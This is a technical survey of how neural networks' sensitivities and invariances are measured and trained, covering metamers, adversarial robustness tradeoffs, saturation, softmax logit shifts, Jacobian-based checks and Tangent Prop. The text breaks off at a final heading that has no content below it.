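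Across 100 photographs, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was relatively sensitive to changes in textured regions, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. This difference remained after training on images with altered textures, which is meant to make networks rely more on shape. When the set of networks included adversarially trained versions, the best pair of image changes separated the networks by training method. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds, so these results show how the networks differ but not which is more like a person.

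Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured directly how far an image can change before people notice. They derived the directions of change from texture statistics of the activity in three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Observers saw an original and an altered image, then one of them again, and said which it matched. Their answers determined the strength of the next alteration. People were less sensitive to changes based on the earliest layer than to those based on deep layers, and the researchers conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well.

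This appears to contradict the results for VGG16, but the experiments measured different things. Berardino and colleagues compared the most and least noticeable changes within a layer, while Kamao and colleagues compared thresholds between layers, scaling each direction by how much natural images vary along it. The networks and their training also differed.

### Metamers

Two stimuli are metamers if they are physically different but produce the same response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognize a network's metamers. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those produced by a photograph. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those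 of random image pairs match each other, and the network assigned it the same class as the photograph. People then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

People usually recognised the object in metamers from early layers. For metamers from the last layers, their accuracy was close to chance (1 in 16), although the networks classified these metamers as reliably as the photographs. This held for five standard networks, tested with 22 people, and for five trained on larger datasets, tested with 21. Two speech recognition networks gave similar results when 20 people tried to identify spoken words. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were little easier for people to recognise.

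Starting the search from noise makes noisy results likely but doesn't fully explain the failure. If a network ignored only the noise that people also disregard, people could still see the object beneath it. When the researchers added a preference for smooth images to the search, people recognised more metamers of an ordinary AlexNet, but still fewer than those of an adversarially trained version.

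Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were also the ones people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network rather than necessary for recognising objects.

Some learned invariances resemble those of biological vision. Cadena and colleagues searched for sets of images that all strongly activated a single hidden unit but differed from one another as much as possible. In one middle layer of VGG-19, they could make the images at least twice, and sometimes 100 times, as different while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of its maximum. Units with random weights were much less invariant. Some trained units responded to a pattern such as a grid wherever its lines fell, much as complex cells in the visual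 cortex respond to stripes. Others kept responding when a shape was slightly deformed. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50 had much less invariance to line position, so training on the same task does not guarantee it.

### Does reducing sensitivity make networks too invariant?

A common defence against faint, misleading changes is to train a network to keep its answer for every change below a chosen size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that this can make the network ignore changes that matter. Suppose an image of a 3 is at distance 2 from an image that people call a 5, and at distance 4 from a slightly shifted copy of the same 3. A network that keeps its answer up to distance 2 or more must call the 5 a 3, but one that keeps its answer only over shorter distances may still misread the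 shifted copy, so no choice of distance rules out both errors.

The argument depends on the distance measure, which here puts the 5 closer to the original than the shifted 3 is. A measure that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, you could correctly label any new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

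The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, where networks can be made robust to fairly large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a similar training digit of another class and altered the test digit to look more like it, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. At the limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new class for 37 percent of the digits altered by the program and 88 percent of those altered by hand.

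When changes at the limit of 0.3 led people to relabel an image, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33 percent of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never agreed. These percentages come from small sets of images, but the larger the changes networks were trained against, the worse they did. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that defended networks were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter people's labels.

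The clearest case is a network that provably keeps the correct label for 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's altered digits, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time, but its labels matched people's labels only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade digits, they matched 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the true class.

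Such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits because the dataset leaves out most of the ambiguous cases. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard to alter with small changes, although it has little to do with being an 8. When they also shifted and rotated the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

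Balasubramanian and colleagues also argue that if a square Jacobian's largest singular value is many times its smallest, lowering the largest to about 1 leaves the smallest close to zero, so the network barely responds to input changes in some direction. This follows only if the ratio between the two values stays the same, and training could instead lower the largest and raise the smallest. The argument also doesn't show that changes in the nearly null direction must matter to people.

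Other evidence suggests that adversarial training can bring a network's invariances closer to those of people. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and others, who found it hard to give visibly different images the same logits in adversarially trained networks. In Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments, people recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of ordinary networks, though still less often than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help.

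These findings are compatible with the MNIST results. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the predicted class stays the same within a fixed distance of a digit, while the metamer experiments matched whole layers of activations and let the image change without limit. A network can wrongly keep its original label for a digit that has been changed into a 5, even though its internal activations have changed. The networks trained on photographs were also robust only to much smaller changes per pixel than the MNIST networks were.

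Greater robustness did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. The metamer study found no significant correlation between robustness and recognisability across 25 adversarially trained networks. It also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, one designed to reduce aliasing and the other with a first stage that imitated the visual cortex. The metamers of the reduced-aliasing version were much easier to recognise.

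## When does a small derivative not mean invariance?

A network can have a derivative close to zero in some direction and still give a very different answer when the input moves further in that direction. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) describes input changes in the Jacobian's null space as leaving the output unchanged "regardless of magnitude". This is true only of the network's linear approximation. In the first worked example, x1² + x2² at (3, 4), a null step of length 5 doubled the output from 25 to 50. A derivative can also be small because of which output the researcher differentiated or which units the input is measured in.

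### Saturation

The function 1/(1 + exp(−10x)), the sigmoid of 10x, has a single input x. At x = 1 its output is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00045, so the first-order rule predicts that moving x to −1 will lower the output by 0.0009. But the output falls to 0.00005, because the slope is much larger between those points, reaching 2.5 at x = 0.

A confident classifier can also have a small derivative without being invariant, because its probabilities barely respond to small changes in its logits. If one of two classes has a logit 10 higher than the other, its probability is 0.99995. An image change that steadily shrinks this gap will barely change the probability until the gap is almost gone.

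The zero slope of an inactive ReLU doesn't show where the unit becomes active. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − 1). Both are zero with zero slope between −1 and 0, but at x = 0.75 the first is 0.75 and the second is still 0. An output can also level off after changing with the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

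Sundararajan, Taly and Yan measured saturation in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They brightened 30 photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the probability of the winning class. For most photographs, this probability levelled off at about 20 percent of full brightness. In a photograph of a camera, most pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera, and blacking out regions to the camera's left and above it raised the probability from 0.994 to 0.997. The logits and the intermediate layers levelled off too, so differentiating the logits instead of the probabilities removes only part of the problem.

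Redundancy can also make a derivative small when the output depends on the input. In a transformer, attention takes a weighted average of values from different positions, and a function called softmax turns a score for each position into weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions that have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, but removing both gives 0. The paper proves that the derivative with respect to each score is close to zero when the heavily weighted positions contribute equally. Lowering both scores together by a tiny amount barely changes the output, because the third position still has almost no weight. The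 output's dependence on the first two positions shows up only when both scores fall by a large amount.

When one knows which part of a network saturates, one can compute that part exactly. *AtP* (2024) does this for attention in language models. It recalculates the attention weights after a change and uses derivatives only for the rest of the network, which misses far fewer important components than using derivatives throughout.

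### Which output to differentiate

Softmax also turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. It divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all of them, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. The amount can even vary with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. For example, take two classes whose logits are x1 and −x1:

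| Function added to both logits | Logit of class A | Logit of class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x1 | −x1 | 2x1 |
| −x1 | 0 | −2x1 | 2x1 |
| 100x2 | x1 + 100x2 | −x1 + 100x2 | 2x1 |

For any given input, all three classifiers give the same probabilities. In the second, the logit of class A does not depend on x1, the only input that affects the classification. In the third, both logits depend strongly on x2, which has no effect on the classification.

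The difference between two logits is safe to interpret, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. So is any weighted sum of logits whose weights add up to zero, such as one logit minus the average of them all. The gradient of the loss for class i has this form:

−∇fi + Σ pj ∇fj,

where fj is the logit of class j and pj its probability. The weights add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

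If J is the full Jacobian of the logits, a direction v leaves the probabilities unchanged to first order exactly when all the entries of Jv are equal. This holds when Jv is zero, so every null direction of the logits is also a null direction of the probabilities. The probabilities can have other null directions too, as the third classifier shows.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a pretrained ImageNet classifier, by deliberately altering the network without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits tend to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities stay the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could, in theory, also produce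 networks with the same probabilities but different logit heatmaps.

Probabilities are unaffected by the arbitrary shift, but they saturate. The difference between the top two logits avoids both the shift and saturation at the output, so it is a good default for testing derivatives. For larger input changes, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the effect on probabilities or accuracy instead of on a single logit.

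### Units and the size of an input change

Suppose a network has outputs 2x1 and x2 and ignores a third input, x3. Its Jacobian has singular values 2, 1 and 0. If x1 is a length in metres and we measure it in centimetres instead, the first output becomes 0.02 times the new input, and the singular values become 1, 0.02 and 0. The zero is unchanged, but the network was most sensitive to length before the change, and now we would class length as ignored if we used a cut-off of 0.1.

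If we replace the input x by Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, the Jacobian J becomes JA⁻¹ and a direction v becomes Av. Their product is still Jv, so an exact null direction stays null. The singular values can change, because they measure the response per unit of length and A can change lengths. Sensitivity to a transformation also depends on the units used to measure it. Sensitivity to rotation is 57.3 times as large per radian as per degree, and its square is about 3,283 times as large, so we can't compare it with sensitivity to shifts until we decide how many degrees are equivalent to one pixel.

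A metric makes that decision explicit by defining the length of an input change. If a matrix M defines the squared length of v as vᵀMv, the singular values become those of JM^(−1/2). Ordinary singular values take M to be the identity matrix, which treats equal changes to any two pixels as equally large. Lengths no longer depend on the units if the metric changes along with the coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives the rules for this change for weights, and the same rules apply to inputs. In the example, dividing the squared change in centimetres by 10,000 restores the singular values 2, 1 and 0.

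The right metric depends on the claim. If the claim is about ordinary variation in the data, one standard deviation along each direction is a sensible unit, which makes M the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. If the claim is about what people can see, the unit should be the smallest change they can see. Two metrics can rank the same directions differently without either ranking being wrong.

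Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input removes the dependence on scale, but makes the result depend on where zero is. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify the same MNIST digits identically, though one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients match, but their gradients times input differ. With the first encoding, a black pixel always scores zero, however much changing it would affect the output.

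Hidden activations have no natural scale. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's activation falls to a tenth. Armenta uses this rescaling to show that distances between hidden activations are partly arbitrary. The rescaling doesn't change derivatives with respect to the input, because these depend only on the function the network computes, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes.

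### How quickly the Jacobian can change

The function x − 0.001 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at x = 0 is zero. Measuring only that slope would suggest that the output does not depend on x. Armenta proves a similar result for ReLU networks. Two networks with the same architecture can have arbitrarily close outputs at every input and still have Jacobians that differ by any chosen amount at a given non-zero input.

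Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, show how much a trained network's gradient can change between nearly identical images. They tested six methods that map the importance of each pixel, including the plain gradient, on VGG-16. For each method, they took 100 ImageNet photographs and adjusted the pixels until the map resembled that of an unrelated photograph, while penalising any change in the output. The adjustments were barely visible and did not change the predicted class of any image. The median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001.

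Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the level sets. When an image moves along a level set, the gradient turns by at most the distance travelled times the greatest curvature. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a point on a circle of radius 5 must travel 7.9 to turn the gradient by 90 degrees, but a point on a circle of radius 0.05 must travel only 0.079. After such a turn, the direction that was null is the most sensitive one. We may therefore learn nothing about an image from a null direction at an almost identical one. Dombrowski and colleagues searched for these images deliberately, though, so ordinary images may not behave this way.

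Derivatives are even less constrained in directions that lead away from the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function on a surface containing the data can be extended to the surrounding space with freely chosen derivatives perpendicular to the surface. For example, if x2 is zero in all the data, the functions x1 and x1 + 100x2 agree on every example, but their derivatives with respect to x2 are 0 and 100.

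A language model can be insensitive to changes in many directions at once because of where its activations lie. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. They replaced one prompt's vector after the first layer with a blend of that vector and another prompt's, changing the proportions in 50 steps. When the prompts were dissimilar, the final layer's output hardly changed while the blend was mostly one vector or the other, but jumped in between. In untrained models the output changed almost steadily, and the jump became sharper with training and model size. The pattern appeared in several model families, though notably not in Gemma.

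Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar pattern in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle, keeping their length constant, and measured how fast the output changed. It changed slowly near a natural activation and fastest about 90 degrees away. The rate of change at the starting point did not distinguish natural activations from artificial ones with similar statistics, but pairs of natural activations had a barrier of high sensitivity between them that artificial pairs generally lacked. A low derivative at a natural activation may therefore reflect the activation's location more than the direction of the change. Checking this requires a comparison with random directions at the same activation.

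### Checks beyond a single derivative

Three checks use more than the derivative at one point: making a finite change to the input, averaging derivatives over noisy copies of it, and averaging them along a path. Their results can differ greatly, as they do for the sigmoid of 10x. The table gives the change each method predicts when x moves from 1 to −1.

| Method | Predicted change in the output |
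|---|---|
| Derivative at x = 1 | −0.0009 |
| Derivative and curvature at x = 1 | −0.010 |
| Average derivative, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | −0.0015 |
| Average derivative, noise of standard deviation 1 | −0.48 |
| Average derivative along the path | −1.00 |
| Making the change and running the network | −1.00 |

Averaging over noise works only if the noise is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it makes gradients harder, though not impossible, to manipulate, but it typically takes 10 to 50 gradient computations. Replacing the ReLUs with smoother functions takes only one. Both methods in effect describe a smoothed version of the network, which can differ from the one in use. A test of invariance should also average the squared responses, as the local equivariance error does.

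The average along the path is exact because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. For a straight path from x to x + d,

f(x + d) − f(x) = (∫ J(x + td) dt) d,

with t running from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divides this total among the inputs, using 20 to 300 gradient computations. A zero share doesn't prove that the network ignores an input. For the smaller of x1 and x2, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) assigns the whole change to x1, because x1 is the smaller throughout. Yet lowering x2 from 3 to 0 at the end would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A total of zero isn't enough either, since the output could rise and fall back along the way.

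Making a change and running the network measures the effect without approximation, but it takes one run per change and covers only the changes tested. For large models with many components to test, researchers often use derivatives instead. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the resulting errors in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They compared the first-order estimate with the true effect of replacing the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation on a different prompt. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential components was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects.

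Adding a curvature term to the first-order estimate takes one extra backward pass and usually reduced the error, in the best case from 7.4 to 0.6 percent. In a task with the model Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22 to 47 percent because the change was too large for the approximation. Splitting the change into five steps brought the error down to 18 percent. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the curvature term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. For a null direction the estimate is zero and the ratio is undefined, so they advise looking at absolute error bounds instead. For the function x1² + x2², the null step from (3, 4) to (−1, 7) has a curvature term of 25, which equals the actual change. But in a saturated region the curvature is also tiny, so a small curvature term can't rule out a large change further away.

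### From a null direction to a claim of invariance

Suppose the derivative of a digit classifier's output with respect to rotation angle is close to zero, and we want to claim that the classifier ignores rotations of up to 15 degrees. Each of the following steps supports this claim by addressing a different way it could be wrong.

1. Define the claim before testing it: the range of angles, the kind of digits, the output and the largest acceptable change. For example, the predicted class must stay the same, and the difference between the top two logits must change by less than 0.5. This provides no evidence, but it settles what would count as a failure.
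2. Measure the derivative for rotation at many digits not used in training, and look at the largest values as well as the average. Small values throughout are evidence of local invariance on digits of this kind.
3. Compare the response with responses to other changes of the same size, under a stated metric. A much smaller response to rotation is evidence that the insensitivity is specific to rotation. Without this comparison, a saturated or constant classifier would pass.
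4. Repeat the comparison with the same architecture before training. The difference between the two networks is evidence of what training contributed.
5. Rotate each digit through the whole range in small steps, in both directions, and record the largest change in the output. This is the main evidence for invariance to real rotations, and it can reveal the effects of saturation and curvature. If the classifier fails at 12 degrees, the claim may still hold for a smaller range.
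6. Bound the derivative between the tested angles, if possible. If the output can't change by more than 0.02 per degree and the tests are one degree apart, no untested angle can differ from the nearest tested one by more than 0.01. Such a bound turns a set of samples into a guarantee for those digits.
7. Combine rotation with other changes that should not matter, such as thinner strokes or a small shift. Stable outputs are evidence that the invariance does not depend on a large lead or on redundant clues that another change could remove.
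8. Make changes that should alter the answer, such as editing a 3 until people read it as a 5, and check that the classifier's answer changes too. This is evidence that the classifier has not achieved its invariance by ignoring the digit's shape.

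## How can training impose a chosen invariance?

If a digit classifier fails the checks above because it responds to small rotations, we can train it to ignore such rotations. We can use data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the training images with their original labels. We can also add a penalty to the training loss on JGx, the network's response to the tangent vector of rotation. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) introduced this penalty and an algorithm for training with it.

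They saw two drawbacks in augmentation. Someone has to choose how far to distort the images and how many copies to make. The copies are also so similar to the originals that each adds little information, which slows learning.

### Building a tangent vector

Simard and colleagues worked with 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. To build the tangent vector for rotation, they rotated an image by a very small angle, interpolating the brightness at each pixel's new position. They then subtracted the original from the rotated image, pixel by pixel, and divided the result by the angle.

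This works only if the brightness changes smoothly with the angle. In a black-and-white image it jumps at every edge, so they blurred the image with a Gaussian filter. A wider blur also extends the invariance, because a first-order approximation holds over longer distances in a smoother image. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues tested different blur widths in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (1998), using a related method that compares pairs of images with tangent vectors. A standard deviation of one pixel worked best. Stronger blurring could close the lower loop of a 5 and make it look like a 6, while weaker blurring made less use of the invariance.

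### The penalty and its gradient

Let t1, t2 and so on be the tangent vectors of the chosen transformations at a training image. Tangent Prop minimises

E + μ Σ ‖Jti‖²,

where E is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the transformations, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If the output should change at a known rate instead of staying the same, the penalty applies to the difference between Jti and that rate.

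In the ordinary forward pass, each unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs x and applies an activation function s. Tangent Prop adds a second forward pass through a linearised copy of the network, which starts from the tangent vector. If ξ denotes the values in this pass, each layer computes

αi = Σ wij ξj, and then ξi = s′(ai) αi.

The result at the output is the Jacobian-vector product Jt.

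To reduce the penalty, training also needs its gradient with respect to the weights. The backward pass therefore carries two quantities for each unit: ψ, the derivative of the loss with respect to α, and y, its derivative with respect to a. With k running over the units of the next layer,

ψi = s′(ai) Σ wki ψk,

yi = s′(ai) Σ wki yk + s″(ai) αi Σ wki ψk.

The last term appears because changing a also changes the slope s′(a) used in the tangent pass. For a ReLU, this term is zero except at the kink. The gradient with respect to the weight wij is xj yi + ξj ψi, and training moves the weight a small step against this gradient.

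As an example, take a network with a single unit, f = (w1x1 + w2x2)², with both weights equal to 1. At the input (3, 4), the tangent vector of rotation is (−4, 3). The ordinary pass gives a = 7, and the tangent pass gives α = −1. The slope of a² at 7 is 14, so the response to rotation is −14. If the penalty is half the squared response, and we leave out the ordinary loss, then ψ = 14 × (−14) = −196 and y = 2 × (−1) × (−14) = 28. The gradient is

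28 × (3, 4) − 196 × (−4, 3) = (868, −476).

Subtracting 0.0001 times this gradient changes the weights to about (0.913, 1.048) and shrinks the response from −14 to about −7.1. Further steps turn the weights towards the direction of (3, 4), where the response is zero. But at the input (4, 3), different weights make the response zero, and only (0, 0) works for both inputs. A network with two such units can compute x1² + x2², which makes the response zero at every input. This fits a warning from Simard and colleagues that a network without enough capacity will not benefit from the penalty.

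Training requires one extra forward and one extra backward pass per tangent vector. One suggestion for speeding up learning is to alternate ordinary updates with tangent updates and use only one tangent vector at a time. Running the trained network requires no extra computation.

### Combinations of transformations

A network that is locally invariant to horizontal and vertical shifts is also locally invariant to diagonal ones. If Jt1 and Jt2 are both zero, then

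J(ut1 + vt2) = uJt1 + vJt2 = 0

for any amounts u and v. Applying two small transformations in turn moves the image by ut1 + vt2, plus terms of second order such as those in uv. Penalising the tangent vectors of two shifts and of rotation about the centre therefore covers small rotations about any point. Six tangent vectors cover all linear changes of the image's coordinates, including shifts.

The argument requires the image to change smoothly with the amount of each transformation. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows how it can fail for bilinear interpolation, which is straight-line interpolation in two dimensions. A pixel's brightness can change at different rates for leftward and rightward shifts, so the response can contain the absolute value of the displacement. Suppose the response is |u + v|, where u and v are the displacements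 from two transformations. At u = 1 and v = −1, measuring each transformation separately and adding the results gives |u| + |v| = 2, but the displacements cancel, so the true response is 0.

Bounja and Sakat tested the consequences on 16,384 transformed copies of 256 photographs. Predictions of whether the top class would change were wrong in 11.97 percent of cases when they added up the separate responses, and in 10.23 percent when they also accounted for the interaction. At a kink, where the image has a different rate of change on each side, Simard and colleagues wrote in 1998 that one could simply pick either rate. Gaussian blurring avoids the problem because the blurred image has no kinks.

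### The first experiments

Simard and colleagues tested Tangent Prop on 480 black-and-white digits, an easy, linearly separable set. They trained on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 digits and tested on a separate 160. The network had two hidden layers and 1,060 free parameters, and the penalty covered horizontal and vertical shifts. Tangent Prop needed fewer training digits than ordinary backpropagation to reach the same accuracy. This shows that knowledge of shifts helps, but because the comparison did not include augmentation, we can't tell whether a penalty is the best way to use it.

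A second experiment compared Tangent Prop with data augmentation. A network with 20 hidden units was trained to learn a function of one variable with three plateaus. Augmentation used several training points on each plateau, while Tangent Prop used one and penalised the slope there. Tangent Prop reached stable performance after 1,300 sweeps through the training set, and augmentation after 8,000. Each sweep took six forward passes with Tangent Prop and nine with augmentation, so the totals were 7,800 and 72,000 forward passes.

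Simard and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the strength of the penalty, which they could make very large. They could strengthen augmentation only by using larger distortions, which would have moved inputs off the plateaus. But this task has a single input and suits a penalty on slopes unusually well.

### Why distorted copies act like a penalty

Despite this difference in speed, the two methods have nearly the same optimum when the distortions are small. Leen (1994), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, proved this for squared error. Suppose we distort an image with target T by a random amount θ, with mean zero and variance σ². Let f be the network's output for the original image, and f′ and f″ the output's first and second derivatives with respect to θ at θ = 0. For small θ, the output for the distorted image is about

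f + θf′ + ½θ²f″.

Subtract this from T, square the result and average over θ. The terms proportional to θ average to zero, which leaves

(T − f)² + σ²(f′)² − σ²(T − f)f″,

plus terms of order σ⁴ if the distribution of θ is symmetric. The first term is the ordinary loss. Since f′ = Jt, the second is the Tangent Prop penalty, with a strength equal to the variance of the distortions. For example, random rotations with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians correspond to a penalty of strength 0.01.

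The third term multiplies the error in fitting the target by the curvature of the output. It is negligible if the model is unbiased, meaning that some choice of weights gives the average target for every input. Augmentation then shifts the best output away from that average by an amount of order σ², and since the term already contains a factor of σ², its contribution is of order σ⁴. If several transformations are applied by uncorrelated random amounts, each has a penalty weighted by its own variance.

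Suppose the output under distortion is 5 + 3θ + 2θ² and θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. The table compares the exact average error with the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty.

| Target | Size of distortion | Exact average error | Ordinary loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0904 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.0504 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 9 |

In the first row, the two nearly agree. In the second, the network misses its target, and the third term lowers the exact error by 0.04. In the last row, the distortion is too large for the approximation to be accurate. So we can't imitate an arbitrarily strong penalty by distorting the images more and more.

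Leen also warns that the result applies only to the best weights. Training may reach them by a different or slower path, so the result does not conflict with the plateau experiment.

Classifiers usually minimise a different loss. For models that are linear in a fixed set of features, *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) finds that augmentation again penalises the variation of the output across copies of an image, weighted by the second derivative of the loss. For a two-class model with logistic loss, that derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident, so augmentation then barely penalises changes in its logits.

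### Random noise and consistency losses

Bishop had already studied training on inputs with added random noise, which is a special case of Leen's result. Noise moves the input in a random direction instead of along a tangent vector. The average squared change in the output is about the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, so adding noise is approximately the same as penalising that squared norm.

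*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) restates Bishop's result for a general loss, where the penalty is proportional to the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the inputs. For squared error, this sum contains the squared gradient and an error term like Leen's. The error term vanishes on average for an unbiased model.

Training with input noise penalizes useful sensitivity as well as unwanted sensitivity. For example, the function 6x1 + 8x2 has zero first-order response to rotation at (3, 4), so a rotation penalty adds nothing there. Input noise of variance 0.01 still adds a penalty of 0.01 × (6² + 8²) = 1.

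A consistency loss compares the network's outputs for an image and its transformed copy. Because it has no target, it can use unlabelled images and lacks the third term in Leen's expansion. *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ghosh and Thiery, 2021) shows that this loss, divided by the squared size of the transformation, approaches the average of ‖Jt‖² as the transformation shrinks. *Tied-Augment* (2023) derives the version for random noise, which again gives the Frobenius norm.

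The consistency loss has an advantage for larger transformations. Ghosh and Thiery describe Jacobian penalties as short-sighted because shifting an image changes its pixels in a highly nonlinear way. When a thin line moves three pixels, it no longer overlaps its old position. Adding three times the tangent vector to the original image instead leaves a bright stripe beside a dark one near the old position. A Jacobian penalty computed at the original image therefore does not measure how the network responds to the line in its new place.

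### Penalising the most damaging direction

In *Invariant Backpropagation*, Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015) choose the direction without a list of transformations. At each training image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. One version, Prediction IBP, uses this gradient in place of Tangent Prop's tangent vector and penalises how much the predictions change along it. Another, Loss IBP, penalises the size of the gradient.

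They compared these methods with ordinary training, adversarial training and Tangent Prop on ten subsets of 10,000 images from each of two datasets. Tangent Prop used five tangent vectors per image, for shifts and scaling in two directions and for rotation.

| Method | Error on MNIST (%) | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.21 | 34.7 | 2.84 |
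| Loss IBP | 1.09 | 33.1 | 4.24 |
| Prediction IBP | 0.90 | 32.6 | 5.20 |
| Adversarial training | 0.89 | 34.7 | 5.40 |
| Tangent Prop | 1.07 | 27.2 | 15.55 |

On CIFAR-10, training the network to ignore chosen changes with Tangent Prop helped much more than training it to resist the most damaging changes, though Tangent Prop took more than five times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, training against the most damaging changes helped more. Demyanov and colleagues' comparison also lacks the obvious baseline, an ordinary network trained on shifted, scaled and rotated copies of the CIFAR-10 images.

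On MNIST, adding the Prediction IBP penalty to training with augmentation still reduced the error, even with the full training set, though by less than it did without augmentation. The two can therefore complement each other when the penalty covers changes that the augmented copies do not contain.

A faster version of Tangent Prop, which penalised the loss's response instead of the predictions' response, gave no improvement on either dataset. Demyanov and colleagues suspect that the two responses are only weakly connected. One reason may be that the loss is almost flat when a prediction is already close to the label, as with the saturated outputs described earlier.

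The invariance also did not extend to other directions. The networks trained with Tangent Prop were the most sensitive to random noise, and their accuracy fell fastest as adversarial changes grew. This is to be expected, since the penalty acts on only five directions per image.

### Building the invariance into the network

One can also choose an architecture that is invariant for any weights. For quarter turns, one can run any function on an image in all four orientations and average the results. Turning the image only reorders the four terms, so the average stays the same. A network can do this more efficiently by sharing weights between rotated copies of its filters.

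| Method | Cost of training | Range | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent penalty | An extra forward and backward pass per tangent vector | Small changes to training images | Approximate |
| Augmentation | More images or longer training | The changes present in the copies | Approximate, as far as the loss requires |
| Consistency loss | An extra pass per transformed copy | The changes present in the copies, including copies of unlabelled images | Approximate |
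| Built-in invariance | Often slower or more specialised layers | Every transformation in the chosen group, for every input | Exact, apart from effects of the pixel grid |

Exact invariance to a whole group of transformations is a drawback when only small transformations preserve the label. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a network that is invariant to all rotations cannot reliably distinguish the two. A tangent penalty applied at upright digits discourages sensitivity only to small rotations, so the network can still distinguish them.

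### Does a learned invariance survive a change in the data?

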